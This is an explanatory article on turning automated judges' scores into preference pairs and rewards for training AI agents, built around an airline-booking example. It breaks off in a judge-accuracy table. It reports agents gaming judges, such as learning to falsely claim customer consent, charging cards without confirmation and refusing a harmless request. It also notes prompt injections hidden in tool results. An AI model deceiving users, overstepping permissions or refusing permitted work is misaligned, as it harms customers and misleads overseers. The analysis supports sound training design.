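# Turning automated judges' scores into preference pairs and process rewards for training AI agents

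## What judges produce and what training methods need

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps to finish a task, for example by calling software tools or clicking through a website. Developers improve agents by letting them attempt tasks, grading the attempts, and adjusting the model so that well-graded behaviour becomes more likely. When no program can grade the attempts exactly, a second language model, called the judge, grades them, often giving several grades for each attempt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of outputs with one marked as better, while reinforcement learning takes a single number for each output. Developers therefore have to convert the judge's grades into one of these forms, and the conversion affects what the agent learns.

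### Agents, attempts and judges

An attempt is one complete run at a task, also called a rollout or trajectory. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) represents a web agent's attempt as a sequence that alternates between what the browser shows and the agent's reasoning and action, ending with a final page. A step is one action together with the situation in which the agent took it. The policy is the model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that gives each possible action a probability.

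Some tasks allow exact grading. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated airline and a simulated shop where an agent talks to a customer, changes bookings or orders through software calls, and must follow a written company policy. Their grader compares the final database with the single correct one and checks the agent's messages for required facts. This is fast and objective, but an attempt can pass and still break the policy, for instance when the agent issues a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. The booking software does not always catch such faults either. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the airline policy in τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, states twice that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules.

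Exact checks can also be too strict. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 attempts by four web agents for success, unintended side effects and repetitive loops. The benchmarks' rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts counted as successes, since a rule written around one expected result can miss another valid one. The most precise language-model judge in the study passed 83.1% of them. However, only 69.8% of the attempts it passed were real successes, compared with 83.8% for the rules. That judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so these figures are out of date, but the comparison shows why a designer might accept more false passes from a judge to identify more of the successes.

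Many tasks need an automated judge because an exact checker requires a known answer or a precise specification. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) observes that many domains offer neither. Judges can also help where an exact checker exists, because a pass/fail result covers only the final answer, not how the model reached it. For this reason, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading by written criteria, treats such grades as a complement to exact checks as well as a substitute for them.

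*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges. A judge can compare two answers or grade one answer alone, with or without a reference solution. On chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Grading each answer alone takes fewer judgments when there are many answers, but it can miss small differences, and the grades may shift when the judge model changes.

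An agent's attempt is harder to grade than a chat answer because the agent's account of what happened may be wrong. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that only read from judges that run checks, such as retrieving a document or inspecting the state of the environment, and base their verdicts on the results. A judge that only reads must grade a flight booking from the transcript, while one that runs checks can look up the reservation.

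Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall (a common mistake), and gives each a weight. In the simplest scoring method, described in *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge marks each criterion true or false, and the output earns the weight of each criterion marked true. A judge can also use a rubric to grade each of several qualities, called dimensions, on a scale.

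Separate scores for each dimension matter because a single score can rise while something else gets worse. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to use tools, and its task reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45. On requests for which the model had no tool, the share of responses that invented or misused one rose from 34.8% to 90.2%, which the reward did not reflect. Most of that rise came with training the model to reason before acting. A version trained without the reasoning step reached only 41.4%, so the single reward was not the whole cause.

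### A running example

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a refundable ticket, and the airline's rules require the agent to get explicit confirmation before charging a card. The agent makes four attempts, and an automated judge grades each from 1 to 5 on task completion, rule compliance and efficiency.

| Attempt | What happened | Task completion | Rule compliance | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
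| A | Books the right ticket and keeps every rule, after needless searches | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| B | Books the right ticket quickly, but charges the card before the customer confirms | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| C | Keeps every rule, but books a ticket that is only partly refundable | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | Wanders through search results, makes a small rule slip and never completes a booking | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A check of only the final database would pass A and B and fail C and D. It would score A no higher than B, even though A waited for the customer to agree and B did not.

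### Preference pairs: the Bradley-Terry model and DPO

The statistical model behind most preference training dates from 1952. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each output $y$ for a situation $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a grader preferring one output to another depends on the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

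Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points predicts the chance that one beats the other. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both rewards leaves the prediction unchanged, but doubling two unequal rewards changes it. A judge's grades from 1 to 5 are therefore not Bradley-Terry rewards as they stand, because a one-point lead doesn't necessarily mean a 73% chance of being preferred.

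Before DPO, the usual procedure had two stages. Developers fitted a reward model to a set of comparisons and then trained the policy by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen starting copy called the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. For any given reward, the best policy under that penalty has a known form: the reference model's probability for each output, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then divided by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

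$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the situation. Two outputs for the same situation share it, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains of each reward is $\beta$ times a logarithm, which can be written for short as $h_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Putting the difference between the two rewards into the Bradley-Terry model yields the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

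$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

- $y_w$ is the chosen output of the pair and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy under training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model.
- $h_\theta(y)$, the logarithm defined above, measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an output. It is zero at the start, when the two models are identical.
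- $\beta$ sets the strength of the tie to the reference model. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move further.
- $\sigma$ turns the difference into the probability that the chosen output wins, and $-\log$ makes the loss large when that probability is low.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data.

At the start of training, both logarithms are zero for every pair, so the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training then doubles the probability of a chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, the term inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139. The predicted probability rises to 53.5% and the loss falls to 0.626.

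The judge's grades determine which output is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, but they do not appear in this formula. On task completion, A beats D by three points and C beats D by one, yet both pairs enter the loss in the same way. Each pair does get a weight during training, but Rafailov and colleagues show that this weight depends on how wrongly the policy currently ranks the two outputs. Relabelling the scale without changing its order, such as replacing 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, therefore produces the same pairs and the same training run.

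DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so it is unaffected by a judge that is too generous to everything, but it also treats a narrow win the same as a large one. If the judge's random variation reverses a one-point gap, the reversed pair counts as much as a correct one. The standard loss cannot use ties, so A and B form no pair when they are compared on task completion alone. Designers can still use the size of the gap before training, when they decide which pairs to keep.

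### Rewards: the GRPO advantage

Reinforcement learning keeps more of the spacing between grades. The method that matters most here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the company DeepSeek. The policy makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task (64 in that paper), and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

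$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. A positive advantage means that the attempt beat the group's average, and the update makes its text more likely. A negative advantage makes it less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by moving the policy's probabilities.

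Suppose now that every reward in the group changes from $r_i$ to $a r_i + b$, with $a$ positive. The mean $\bar r$ becomes $a\bar r + b$ and the standard deviation $s$ becomes $as$, so the new advantage is

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a \bar r + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

which is the old one. The rule-compliance grades of the four attempts are 5, 2, 5 and 4, with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.22. Moving them to a scale from 0 to 1 gives 1, 0.25, 1 and 0.75, and the advantages stay the same. Each dimension, taken alone, gives the following:

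| Attempt | Advantage on task completion | Advantage on rule compliance | Advantage on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.96 | +0.82 | −0.45 |
| B | +0.96 | −1.63 | +1.34 |
| C | −0.58 | +0.82 | +0.45 |
| D | −1.35 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The constants $a$ and $b$ may even differ from task to task. A judge can grade every attempt at one task a point too high without doing damage, but grading only some of them too high is harmful because it changes their scores relative to the rest of the group.

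Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates trivial differences between grades, which may be nothing but the judge's own variation. If a judge gives four attempts 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1, the last one receives an advantage of +1.73, the same as it would for grades of 1, 1, 1 and 5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the resulting bias towards tasks whose rewards vary little, along with a proposal to drop the division. However, dropping it gives less weight to hard tasks on which only a few attempts succeed.

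How far the invariance holds depends on the implementation. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses rewards of 0 or 1 and subtracts only the mean. A shift still cancels, but a scale four times as wide makes updates four times as strong. Versions that also divide by the standard deviation usually add a small constant to it to avoid division by zero, as in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026). Rescaling then has little effect only while the spread of the rewards is much larger than the constant. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on how the software calculates the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of four would change B's −1.63 on rule compliance to −1.41.

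When a judge gives every attempt in a group the same grade, each grade minus the group average is zero, so the group provides no training signal. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a related result for a mixed reward, in which a judge's score for a model's reasoning modifies a reward for whether that reasoning leads to a correct execution. If the judge's score is constant within a group, the mixed reward is a shifted and positively rescaled copy of the execution reward, so the judge's score has no effect under GRPO. A judge that calls nearly everything good therefore adds almost nothing to training, even if it is nearly always right.

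A judge's output can be converted into a different form for training. *Many Voices, One Reward* uses the same rubric score to pick the preferred output, which is the one with the higher score, and as the reward for GRPO. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the judge compares every pair of attempts in a group on safety and appropriateness. An attempt gets 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, and its reward is the sum of these results. A group of four attempts requires six calls to the judge.

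If such a judge ranked the four bookings by rule compliance in the same order as the grades, the sums would be 2.5 for A and C, 1 for D and 0 for B. D's advantage would then be −0.47 instead of the zero it had under the grades. Comparisons preserve the order, but the spacing now comes from counting wins, which turns D's neutral signal into a discouraging one.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

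An outcome reward applies to a whole attempt, while a process reward applies to an individual step. With an outcome reward, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy wrote during the attempt, and leaves out text from the environment. This is a problem in attempt B, where a low grade for breaking the rules discourages the sensible flight search along with the premature charge to the card.

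The distinction comes from a decade of work on learned rewards. Christiano and colleagues trained agents in video games and robot simulations by showing people two clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. The system fitted a Bradley-Terry reward for individual moments to these comparisons, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, so the researchers shifted the rewards to a mean of zero.

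*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) then used AI feedback in place of human labels for harmlessness. A language model picked the better of two responses according to a written principle, so the unit of judgement was now a whole response. Around ten principles replaced tens of thousands of human labels, although people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

Work on mathematics revived step-level feedback, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared supervising each step with supervising only the final answer on school math problems. Without a reward model, the two methods produced similar rates of wrong answers, 22.3% with process supervision and 23.5% with outcome supervision. The difference in reasoning was much larger: among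 solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% contained at least one wrong step for the best model trained by reinforcement directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based model. Using a reward model trained only on outcome labels closed much of that gap, so step labels were not the only way to get sound reasoning.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) took step labelling much further. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and a model was trained on those labels to predict whether each step was correct. This model picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2% of a set of harder competition problems, clearly beating a model trained on outcomes. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9% and the outcome-trained model 63.8%. The experiment tested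 only selection, because the researchers deliberately did not train the solution-writing model against the step rewards.

In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with step-level process rewards beat GRPO with outcome rewards on two mathematics benchmarks. But Liu and colleagues, reviewing the later literature, find the advantage of process rewards less clear in reinforcement learning than in selection. Outcome rewards sometimes do better, and noisy step rewards give the policy more errors to exploit.

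A further problem with agents is that the merit of one action in a longer task is often unclear until later, whereas a line of algebra is right or wrong. A search for flights on the day after the requested date could be a mistake or a useful check for a cheaper refundable fare. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the usual response, which is to estimate an action's value from how attempts turn out. Unlike the labels in mathematics, these estimates measure whether a step helped rather than whether it was correct, so they could credit B's unconfirmed charge, which helped to complete the booking.

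### From grades to a training signal

Before converting the grades in the table into a training signal, a designer needs to know how large a gap between two grades must be to reflect a difference between the attempts rather than inconsistency in the judge's grading. For example, D received a 4 for rule compliance, but the judge might give it a 5 on a second reading. That one-point change would raise D's advantage on rule compliance from zero to +0.58 and remove the preference for A over D on that dimension.

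The next step is to decide which attempts are better overall. Four attempts make six possible pairs. A and C each beat D on every dimension, but in the other four pairs the dimensions disagree. For example, B and C were both quicker than A, but B broke a rule that A kept and C booked a worse ticket. Which attempt is better in these cases depends on how much each dimension weighs, or on whether a rule violation should disqualify an attempt outright. Neither DPO nor GRPO determines this.

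The designer then picks a training method, which determines how long the judge is needed. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the judge can grade once and someone can inspect the result before training begins. GRPO needs grades for new attempts throughout training, as the policy changes. It also uses all four attempts, while DPO needs a rule for which of the six possible pairs to include.

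Whether to grade whole attempts or single steps is a separate choice. Grades for whole attempts are enough to train on, but they cannot direct the correction to the step where B charged the card. Grading each step makes this possible if the judge knows what each step contributed, but it requires more judgements and creates more opportunities for error.

Finally, the designer has to consider how the judge's mistakes will affect training. Overlooking an occasional unconfirmed charge at random weakens the signal. But if the judge overlooks these charges whenever the agent's closing message claims that the customer agreed, the policy can learn to make that claim.

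## Deciding what the judge grades and on what scale

In the airline example, the judge graded whole attempts one at a time, on three dimensions, from 1 to 5. It could instead have graded single steps, answered yes or no, or picked the better of two bookings. These design choices affect which attempts get different rewards, and therefore what the policy learns.

### Whole attempts or single steps

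Grading whole attempts takes far fewer judgements than grading each step. If each of the four bookings took ten steps, grading them on three dimensions would take 12 grades for whole attempts and 120 for steps. Some developers grade every step anyway. The reward model Similar, for example, scores each step on five dimensions. Step grades are most useful when attempts are long and mix good actions with bad ones, as attempt B does.

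A judge can also read every step and still return a single grade. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, the judge sees the agent's reasoning and tool calls, so it can mark down an unsafe action even when the final answer looks acceptable. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents for travel planning and online research, also gave its judge the reasoning and tool calls along with the answer. In the airline example, a judge that read only the closing message could not tell that B had charged the card too early.

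If grades for whole attempts are too coarse to single out bad steps, the policy keeps repeating a harmful step that usually accompanies a good result. When grading individual steps, a judge that sees too little of the attempt gives low marks to actions whose purpose becomes clear only later.

### One overall grade or separate criteria

With one overall grade, the judge must weigh a broken rule against a correct ticket, and it may weigh them differently each time. A and B could both receive a 4 for opposite reasons. Grading each criterion separately keeps those reasons distinct and makes the judge check each one.

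Rubrics help only if their criteria are good. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, asked GPT-4o to pick the better response in 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, a test of judges. It was right 55.6% of the time without criteria, but only 42.9% of the time with criteria that a model had written from the task alone. Accuracy rose to 66.8% with criteria from a model that had also seen sample responses, and to 73.3% after those criteria were refined.

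If more than two of eight sample responses satisfy a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most responses meet does little to distinguish them. The procedure then removes overlapping criteria and any that favour a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's. Refinement increased the average list from about 7 criteria to about 20. A second judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gained less. It did slightly worse with criteria based on sample responses than with no criteria (56.0% against 57.4%), and refinement raised the figure to 64.8%.

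StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that writes research reports. StepFun observed that the quality of the grading criteria often matters more for agreement with human experts than the strength of the judge model.

The evidence from training is less clear. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a research agent both ways, with the same starting policy, judge and criteria. After one pass through the training data, GRPO with a grade for each criterion scored 42.8 on a benchmark of research reports, and GRPO with one overall grade scored 38.6. The same model supplied the training rewards and graded the benchmark. When a different model graded it, the overall grade did better, scoring 30.5 against 24.2 for separate criteria. Each policy came from a single training run, so neither result is firm, but the reversal suggests that some of the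 advantage of separate grades was specific to the training judge.

Criteria are poor if nearly every attempt satisfies them, or if the judge agrees with people less often when given the criteria than when not. A designer can check for both problems before training starts.

### Yes or no, three points, or 0 to 10

A yes/no scale is simple to apply but produces many ties. Suppose the airline's judge graded only whether an attempt followed every rule. A and C would get a yes, and B and D would get a no. D's small slip would count the same as B's unconfirmed charge, and both would receive an advantage of −1 under GRPO, whereas D's advantage was zero on the scale from 1 to 5.

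*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how such choices affect training. The researchers used GRPO, with eight sampled responses per question, to train two small policies (1.5 billion and 1.7 billion parameters) to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. One of two judges (3 billion or 20 billion parameters) supplied the rewards by checking each response against written criteria. In the standard setup, the judge handled one criterion per call, writing a critique and then answering true or false. The researchers changed one of these features at a time. A larger model then graded the trained policies on two test sets per subject, giving 16 comparisons for each change to the judge's instructions. The policies wrote answers rather than acting as agents, so the results apply to agents only by analogy.

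They also tracked how often rewards coincided. The tie rate of a group is the share of its response pairs that have identical rewards:

$$\text{tie rate} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)/2} \sum_{a<b} \mathbb{1}[r_a = r_b]$$

Here $m$ is the number of responses in a group, $m(m-1)/2$ is the number of pairs they form, and $\mathbb{1}[r_a = r_b]$ is one when two rewards are equal and zero otherwise. The reported figure is the average over all groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every response has the same reward, so those groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

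Suppose six of eight responses earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. The eight responses form 28 pairs, and the six equal ones form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%. GRPO can still use the group because the scores are not all equal, but the top six responses all receive the same advantage of +0.47, whatever their differences. The other two receive −0.28 and −2.56. DPO could use only the 13 untied pairs.

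Ratings from 0 to 10 lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the uniformity rate in seven. Policies trained on ratings scored higher than those trained on true/false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons: seven of the eight with the larger judge, but only three of the eight with the smaller one. Many of the differences were no bigger than the variation between repeated runs.

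Compared with true/false verdicts, ratings made the smaller judge more accurate in three of four settings and the larger judge less accurate in all four. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined verdicts of three stronger models, not against people. Despite being less accurate, the larger judge's ratings usually trained better policies than its true/false verdicts did, perhaps because the ratings separated more responses. The accuracy figures for the two scales are not strictly comparable, because a rating one point off the consensus counts as 90% right, while a wrong true/false verdict counts as entirely wrong.

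StepFun instead reduced the number of grades. Its first judge marked each criterion as fully satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Strong models agreed less often with each other, and with human experts, on "partially satisfied" than on the other two grades, so StepFun kept only 1 and 0. Partial satisfaction now counts as 0 for a criterion that describes something desirable, and as 1, with the full penalty, for one that describes a fault. Under this scoring, D would lose all the credit for keeping the rules because of its small slip.

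Differences between the two projects may explain why they favoured different scales. StepFun trained its agent with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that does not compare attempts within a group, so ties matter less than they do in GRPO. It also used so many criteria that each report needed dozens of judge calls, and many yes/no answers add up to a fine scale. Twenty equally weighted criteria give 21 possible totals, while the three airline dimensions would give four. Disagreement over a middle grade also matters more on a short scale. Judges who differ between "partially" and "fully" are half the scale apart, while judges who differ between 7 and 8 out of 10 are a tenth of the scale apart.

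A scale with more points does not always make a judge agree more closely with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of the same 150 items by 12 graduate students and six language models on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models' average rating agreed with the students' average most closely on 0 to 5 and least closely on 0 to 10. The best scale varied between benchmarks, and the study did not include yes/no grades. Its measure also counts it as disagreement when a judge scores every item too high by the same amount, although adding the same amount to every score in a group does not affect GRPO. The result is a reason to try a scale of 0 to 5 first, but it doesn't show that this scale trains better agents.

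High tie and uniformity rates indicate that a scale is too coarse. If the scale is too fine, the judge's repeated grades for the same attempt vary by several points. A designer can also get fractional scores from a short scale by using the probability that the judge gives to each possible grade.

### Critique before or after the verdict

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training usually produced better policies when the judge gave its verdict before its critique, even though writing the critique first makes the judge work through the evidence before deciding. Putting the verdict first gave the best or tied-for-best average score in 12 of 16 comparisons. Putting the critique first did so in three, as did giving a verdict with no critique.

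The benefit depended on the judge. The verdict-first order was best or joint best in all eight comparisons with the 3-billion-parameter judge, but in only four of eight with the larger one. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can write an inaccurate critique and then base its verdict on it. If such a judge first wrote that the customer had agreed to buy the ticket, it would probably then pass attempt B. The risk is presumably smaller for judges that write more accurate critiques, and the experiment included none of the strongest models.

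A high tie rate is a reason to investigate a judge, but the same results show that a lower one does not guarantee better training. With the smaller judge, putting the verdict first increased ties in all four settings and still led to better policies. In one setting with the larger judge, leaving out the critique raised the tie rate from 34.8% to 69.4%, yet the policy's test scores hardly changed.

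A poor choice of order can produce critiques that do not support their verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues had another model check whether they matched, the verdict-first order did better than the critique-first order in seven of eight settings. Part of that advantage is expected, since a judge that has already given its verdict can write the critique to fit. The critique may then be less useful to a developer who wants to know what drove the grade.

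### One criterion per call or all at once

Grading all criteria in one call would reduce the number of calls for the four airline bookings from 12 to four, and the saving grows with the number of criteria. But the judge then has to divide its attention among the criteria, and an early verdict can influence later ones.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, policies did better in only six of 16 comparisons when the judge graded all criteria in one call. The judge's accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the uniformity rate rose in all eight. The worst case was the smaller judge on science questions, where the share of groups with no training signal rose from 2.6% to 33.8% for one policy.

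The smaller judge also became more lenient, marking more criteria as satisfied at every position in the list, especially in the early and middle positions. The larger judge changed much less. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a policy and a judge of 7 billion parameters each, each arrangement won two comparisons. Batching is therefore easier to justify with a capable judge. A designer can test for the problem by grading a sample both ways and then shuffling the list, because the verdict on one criterion should not depend on the other criteria in the list.

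Making each call to the judge cheaper also saves money. StepFun had a strong model score reports against criteria and explain its scores, then trained a dedicated judge on those examples. That judge supplied the rewards and was cheap enough for large-scale training.

### With or without a reference

A reference gives the judge something to check against, so the judge needs less knowledge of its own. For the airline task, the reference could be a note of the correct flight and fare, which would make it easy to see that C had booked a ticket that was only partly refundable. The drawback is that the judge can reject valid successes that differ from the reference, as exact checks did in many cases in the study of web agents by Lù and colleagues. A complete reference attempt is riskier than a reference result, because the judge may mark an agent down for taking sensible steps in a different order.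 A low grade for an attempt that succeeded by another route is a sign of this problem.

Few experiments test this choice directly in agent training, but one in *ArenaRL* comes close. It used one of the policy's own attempts as the reference, or anchor, generated by always taking the most probable next token. The judge compared every other attempt in the group with this anchor, so a group of eight needed only seven comparisons. After training, the agent beat reference answers from strong commercial models 27.8% of the time on travel tasks, compared with 32.9% for an agent trained with comparisons between all pairs. Comparisons with an anchor show which attempts are better than it, but give little information about the order of two attempts that beat it by a similar amount.

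### Grading alone or comparing two attempts

A pointwise judge grades each attempt alone, while a pairwise judge compares two attempts. Liu and colleagues recommend pointwise grading when each output needs its own score, and pairwise judging when relative order matters more. GRPO and DPO both learn from relative order, so pairwise judging is an obvious candidate for training.

Pairwise comparison helps most when attempts are similar. *ArenaRL* reports that as a policy improves and its attempts become more alike, their pointwise scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. Regrading an attempt changed its score by about as much as scores differed between attempts. GRPO then magnifies this noise when it divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

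*Learning When to Act or Refuse* presents MOSAIC, a method that trains agents to plan, check for safety where needed, and then act or refuse. Its main reward comes from a judge that compares pairs of attempts. MOSAIC's developers at Microsoft Research chose pairwise judging for two reasons. A pointwise judge needs an absolute standard of acceptable behaviour that works across very different tasks and tools, while a pairwise judge only has to decide which of two attempts is better. The pointwise judge they considered also gave only two labels, appropriate and inappropriate, which would leave more groups of attempts with uniform rewards.

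An attempt's reward is its number of wins plus half its number of ties. In one group from its training, a user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy, and the agent had access to a relevant file:

| Attempt | Against the refusal | Against the general answer | Against the list from memory | Against the answer from the file | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
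| Gives a general answer | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lists frequencies from memory | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reads the file and answers from it | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | – | 2.5 |

The judge's preferences do not form a consistent order. The answer from the file beat the refusal and the refusal beat the general answer, yet the general answer tied with the answer from the file. Adding up the rows still produces a usable ranking, but it also passes the judge's mistakes on to the policy. Refusing earned the second-highest reward even though the request was harmless.

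Comparing every pair of $n$ attempts takes $n(n-1)/2$ judge calls, which is six for MOSAIC's groups of four, 28 for a group of eight, and 2,016 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

Training with MOSAIC gave better results on most safety measures than training with the two-label pointwise judge. The MOSAIC agent refused 87% of harmful tasks, compared with 79% under pointwise rewards. Malicious instructions hidden in the results of tool calls succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 44%. These figures come from single training runs, and six further runs of MOSAIC varied considerably. The pointwise result for hidden instructions fell outside the 95% confidence interval from those six runs, but the one for refusing harmful tasks did not. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of comparing attempts, because the pairwise judge separated them more finely too. A pointwise rating from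 0 to 10 might have closed some of the gap.

Yang and colleagues offer a better test because their pointwise judges already used a scale from 0 to 10. After one pass through the training data, comparing all pairs scored 46.3, and the best pointwise method scored 42.8. That advantage disappeared after the second pass, when comparing all pairs scored 50.6 and a pointwise variant of GRPO that standardises the scores for each criterion separately scored 50.7. Pairwise training took 89 hours, compared with an average of 11 for the pointwise methods.

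Tournaments reduce the number of comparisons. Yang and colleagues ran repeated knockout rounds within each group and gave an attempt a point for every win. Three repeats needed 21 calls instead of 28 and scored 52.3 after the first pass. Four repeats scored 46.3, so the extra comparisons did not reliably help. Some of the difference may be chance, because these are results from single runs.

The *ArenaRL* tournament first ranks the attempts by comparing each with the anchor, then uses that ranking to keep strong attempts apart in the early rounds. It takes 14 comparisons for eight attempts, and the agent trained this way won 32.5% of the time, almost the same as the 32.9% for an agent trained by comparing all 28 pairs. An agent trained with a randomly drawn double-elimination tournament, which also takes 14 comparisons, won 30.2% of the time.

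In the main travel experiment, the *ArenaRL* agent won 41.8% of comparisons and an agent trained with pointwise GRPO won 16.4%. Comparing attempts probably helps less than that gap suggests, because the pointwise judge saw only the final answers while the pairwise judge also saw the steps.

Developers can also use comparisons to train the judge and then have it grade each response separately. *IRPM* (2026) trains a pointwise judge on preference pairs by having it score the chosen and rejected responses and rewarding it according to how the two sets of scores compare. Because the trained judge doesn't need to compare new responses with each other, the computation needed to judge a group no longer grows with the square of its size.

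A pairwise judge may favour an attempt because of its position in the prompt. In one MOSAIC run, the judge preferred the attempt shown first in about 60% of comparisons. Randomising the order keeps this bias from helping any attempt on average, but makes the rewards noisier. *ArenaRL* instead judges each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. Pairwise judging can also become less informative during training. In MOSAIC, ties rose from about half of all comparisons to about three-quarters.

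A comparison also cannot show whether either attempt was acceptable. If all four airline bookings charged the card without asking the customer, one would still win, and the policy would learn to imitate it. A separate yes/no check for confirmation would catch the fault in all four.

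## Testing the judge's reliability and calibrating its scores

Before training, a designer can compare the judge's grades with labels from people who know the task. For the airline agent, staff who know the booking rules would label a sample of attempts by the model the airline plans to train. The designer would use some labels to improve the judge's instructions and keep the rest for a final test. Other checks, such as having the judge grade the same attempt several times to see how much the score varies, need no labels.

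### Agreement with experts and the two error rates

The simplest measure of a judge's reliability is the share of its verdicts that match the experts'. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to make tool calls in parallel, reports that the judge supplying its reward agreed with human labels on 100 attempts 89% of the time for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for utility. A smaller judge agreed equally often on quality but only 76% of the time on faithfulness, so each dimension needs its own test.

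Agreement can look high when most attempts deserve the same label. If only 18% of attempts are good, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the experts 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the judge and the experts kept their pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of one. For the judge that rejects everything, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.82, so kappa is zero.

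Kappa does not separate the two kinds of error, which have different effects on training. A false positive rewards a bad attempt, while a false negative withholds reward from a good one. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, shows how different the two rates can be. Its judge and human raters gave these verdicts on GPT-4o's answers:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
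|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
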